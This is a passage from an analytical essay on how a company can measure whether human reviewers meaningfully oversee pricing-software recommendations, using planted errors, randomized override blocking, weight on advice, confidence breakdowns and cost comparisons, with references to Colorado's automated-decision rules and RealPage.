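The company can also plant errors. Suppose it adds 100 wrong recommendations to the month's 10,000 real ones, and the reviewers catch 60. The 95 percent range for this catch rate is about 50 to 70 percent, which is consistent with the 58 percent from the audit.

The agreement is encouraging because the two methods have different weaknesses. The audit depends on someone recognizing the real errors. With planted errors, the company knows which ones they are but can't be sure that they resemble real ones. If the reviewers had caught 95 of the 100 planted errors, those errors would probably have been too easy to spot. But neither method would reveal a kind of error that nobody at the company knows about.

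Planting errors takes skilled work, because someone has to invent plausible mistakes and make sure none reaches a customer. It may also make reviewers trust good software less, since they can't tell a planted mistake from a real one. The company could tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when.

A department could raise its catch rate by warning reviewers that a test is coming or by planting only obvious errors, such as misplaced decimal points. Reviewers could raise it by overriding anything that looks odd. Suppose that next month they catch 80 of 100 planted errors but also override 15 percent of the right recommendations. The catch rate has gone up mostly because reviewers have become more suspicious, while d′, the measure of how well they tell right from wrong recommendations, has fallen slightly from about 2.1 to 1.9. The company should never report the catch rate without the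 share of right recommendations that reviewers override.

### Measuring what overrides earn

The audit found that 500 overrides replaced wrong recommendations, but the reviewers' own prices might have been just as bad. The company can block some overrides at random, as Zalando did, and measure whether the reviewers' prices earned more than the recommended ones.

Blocking overrides for a month might not be enough. Suppose an override gains €20 on average, while profit varies between products with a standard deviation of €200. If the company blocks half of the month's 800 overrides, its estimate of the average gain will have a margin of error of about €28, so it couldn't tell whether the overrides were useful. Blocking half for a year would cut the margin to about €8 but cost €96,000 in lost gains. Blocking only a tenth for a year would cost about €19,000 and give a margin of about €13, which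 is enough to detect a €20 gain.

This indicator is harder to fake than most, but people can still distort it. A manager who knows that the company might block some discounts could request more discounts. A company that wants to abolish overrides could end the test before it has to sell the leftover stock at clearance prices.

### The gap between recommended and final prices

The difference between the recommended and final price shows whether overrides change prices much, and it is easy to calculate because both figures are already in the log. If 600 of the 800 overrides moved the price by less than 1 percent, then 98 percent of all final prices were within 1 percent of the software's recommendation, although the acceptance rate was 92 percent.

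Companies should look at the absolute size of the gaps between recommended and final prices, as well as the average gap. A manager who raises the recommended price of one room by €50 and lowers another by €50 has an average gap of zero but has made two large changes. Weighting the gaps by revenue also helps, because a change to a bestseller then counts for more than a change to a product that rarely sells.

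Like a high acceptance rate, a small gap between recommended and final prices does not prove rubber-stamping. The gap is also easy to manipulate. Reviewers can widen it by making arbitrary changes, and a vendor can narrow it by recommending prices close to those its customers already charge.

### Recording the reviewer's own price first

None of these figures shows what the reviewer would have done without the software. To find out, the company can hide some recommendations until the reviewer has entered a price.

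Suppose it does this for 500 randomly chosen cases. In 300 of them, the reviewer's price is close to the recommendation, and the reviewer accepts it. In the other 200, the two prices differ substantially, but the reviewer accepts the recommendation in 160 of them. The acceptance rate is still 92 percent, but the reviewer accepts the recommendation in 80 percent of the disagreements.

This kind of record would help settle a dispute over Colorado's August draft. One version presumed that software had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and made a matching decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that a person can reach the same result independently. According to the law firm Ogletree, the draft would have let employers rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment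 before seeing the output.

For prices, researchers who study advice often calculate how far a person moves toward it:

Weight on advice = (final price − own price) / (recommended price − own price)

The weight a manager gives a recommendation is the share of the recommended price change that the manager made, measured from the price the manager chose before seeing the recommendation instead of from yesterday's price. If an audit later sorts the recommendations into good and bad ones, the company can calculate the average weight the manager gave each kind. A manager who gives both kinds the same weight isn't telling them apart.

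Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for decisions with a right answer in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, these were roughly 34 and 80 percent. Someone who switched at random would have scores adding up to about 100 percent, however often they switched. The scores in these datasets add up to 114 percent, so people were only a little better than random at deciding when to switch.

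*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes two mistakes people make when they rely on algorithmic recommendations. They may follow the recommendations too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow them about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Learning how accurate the software is might correct the first mistake, but correcting the second requires better information about individual cases.

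All of these measures miss errors that the reviewer and the software share. If both overlook a new train station, they will agree on a rent that is too low.

Recording 500 prices a month takes 25 hours at three minutes each. Reviewers can defeat the purpose by entering yesterday's price every time or by finding the recommendation on another screen. Deciding first may not make people better reviewers, since the doctors who judged heartbeats before seeing the AI's verdict did no better. I'd use it only to measure how independent reviewers are.

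### Time and information

If the company's reviewers spend 40 hours a month on 10,000 recommendations, they spend an average of about 14 seconds on each. They can't have investigated every price, even if company policy requires it. Time records can therefore rule out careful review of every case, but they can't show that it happened. A reviewer may leave a price open on the screen while doing something else, or recognize a sensible price in two seconds.

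A minimum time per case would be particularly easy to game, because reviewers would wait before clicking. Colorado's adopted rules avoid this problem because their test is whether the decision-maker had the time "reasonably necessary" for the review. Even that could be hard to document. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, writes that the industry tracked how fast recruiters worked but never how they decided.

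Records of which information people opened are more useful if the company knows which information they needed. Suppose some of the planted errors conflict with the renovation schedule. If a manager accepts them without opening the schedule, the company has learned why the manager missed them. If the manager opened it and still accepted them, more time or better access probably won't help. Collecting these records means monitoring employees closely, and some will open every file just to leave a record.

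### Acceptance by stakes and confidence

Suppose reviewers accept 95 percent of the recommendations that the software labels high confidence and 80 percent of those it labels low confidence. They may be concentrating on doubtful cases, or they may have learned to refuse one in five low-confidence recommendations without reading them.

The audit can also help assess human oversight. Its 300 cases included 248 high-confidence prices, of which 3 were wrong, and 52 low-confidence prices, of which 9 were wrong.

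| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Accepted | 7,600 | 1,600 |
| Wrong in the audit sample | 3 of 248 | 9 of 52 |
| Estimated accepted errors | 92 | 277 |

About three quarters of the accepted errors seem to be among the low-confidence recommendations, even though the reviewers were more skeptical of those. With only 52 cases, the true error rate in that group could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Next month, the company could audit 150 prices from each group, as long as it weights the results by group size when estimating the total.

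The company might similarly break down the acceptance rate by stakes, comparing small price changes with large ones, or cheap products with ones that bring in a lot of revenue. It needs to count unopened cases separately, since reviewers may open only the large changes on busy days, as the hotel managers seem to have done.

The breakdown takes little work once the software produces a confidence score, but it is useful only if the score reflects how likely a recommendation is to be right. A vendor could hide difficult cases by labeling nearly everything high confidence. To check this, the company can test whether recommendations with high scores are wrong less often than those with low scores.

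### Whether overrides lead to fixes

Suppose 200 of the 500 wrong recommendations that reviewers caught occurred because the software didn't know which buildings were under renovation. If the company connects the software to the renovation schedule, those errors and the resulting overrides disappear. With everything else unchanged, the acceptance rate rises from 92 to 94 percent.

The catch rate falls from 58 to about 45 percent (300 of about 670 errors) because the fix removed errors the reviewers always caught and left the ones that are harder to spot. The reviewers haven't become worse at their job, but a company that judged them only by their catch rate would penalize them for reporting the problem.

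A company can check whether it learns from overrides by tracking how often the same reason for overriding comes up again after a supposed fix. Counting closed complaints is less informative, because staff can close them without changing anything. If managers expect their disagreements to reach the boss, as the government alleges happened with RealPage, they may stop giving reasons or stop overriding.

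Companies also shouldn't feed every override back into the software as a correction. In the example, 300 of the 800 overrides changed recommendations that were right, so the company would be training the software on 300 mistakes a month. Someone has to sort the overrides first. This is expensive, but it also shows which reviewers need help.

### Why override targets backfire

A company worried about rubber-stamping might tell its reviewers to override at least 10 percent of recommendations. The reviewers in the example override 8 percent, so they would need 200 more overrides a month. They would already have changed any prices they knew were wrong, so the easiest way to reach the target is to slightly change 200 prices they would otherwise have accepted.

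Only about 4 percent of the accepted recommendations are wrong, so about 8 of the 200 extra overrides would happen to replace a wrong price, and the other 192 would replace right ones. The company would report 25 percent more overrides, but the catch rate would rise by only about one percentage point. The target would also do more harm as the software improved, because reviewers would have fewer errors to find but would still need 1,000 overrides.

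A maximum override rate has the opposite problem. A reviewer who has used up the month's overrides has to accept the next bad price, even if it is obviously wrong.

Colorado's adopted rules create a weaker version of the same incentive. According to Staney, an employer can use a past decision that went against the software's output as one piece of evidence of independent review. Such a decision is reasonable evidence that disagreement is possible. But an employer could keep a few disagreements on file for this purpose, and they would not show how its recruiters handled the other applicants.

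The override rate is still worth recording because a sudden change can mean that the software has started to fail or that reviewers have stopped checking its recommendations. The rate is useful for deciding when to investigate, provided nobody's bonus depends on it.

### When people should review something other than each price

Even good reviewers may cost more than they save. Suppose the company's reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 10,000 recommendations, and each review costs €1. Correcting a wrong price gains €30 on average, and overriding a right one loses €10. The monthly results might look like this.

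| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Gain from overrides | €2,000 | €10,000 | €12,000 |
| Cost of review | €8,000 | €2,000 | €10,000 |
| Net result | −€6,000 | €8,000 | €2,000 |

Reviewing every recommendation earns the company €2,000 a month. Reviewing only the low-confidence fifth would earn €8,000. The objection that review isn't worth its cost therefore applies only to the other four fifths.

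The company would still need some oversight of the other 8,000 prices. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting individual outputs in real time from systemic oversight, in which people watch how the whole system behaves over days or weeks and redesign or retrain it if necessary. They also describe compliance oversight, in which someone checks that the system follows laws and contracts. For the high-confidence prices, employees could limit how far the software may move a price, audit a random sample every month and investigate unusual patterns.

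Having people look for faults in the system is usually better than having them review every decision when there are many decisions, each mistake does little harm, and someone can reverse it quickly. It is also better when many errors have the same cause. For example, one employee who notices that pricing software lacks the renovation schedule can prevent 200 errors a month that a team reviewing every price would have to catch one at a time.

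Reviewing individual cases makes more sense when a mistake is expensive or hard to undo, or when the reviewer often has information the software lacks, as with the merchants who knew which new car parts were selling. A person who challenges a decision about them may also have a legal right to individual review. Staney reports that Colorado's adopted rules give an employer 45 days to complete a review requested by a rejected applicant and bar the use of AI to assist in it.

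The table above covers only effects on the company's own finances. If a landlord also wants oversight to prevent profitable rents that drive families out, the limits and the audit's definition of an error must include that harm.

Limits on automatic approval also need checking, because a limit that looks cautious for one decision can allow large changes over time. RealPage's default settings let auto-accept approve changes of up to 8 percent a week. A $2,000 rent raised by the maximum every week would reach about $2,720 after four weeks, a 36 percent increase, without needing a manager's approval. Someone who compared rents with the previous month's would notice the increase immediately.
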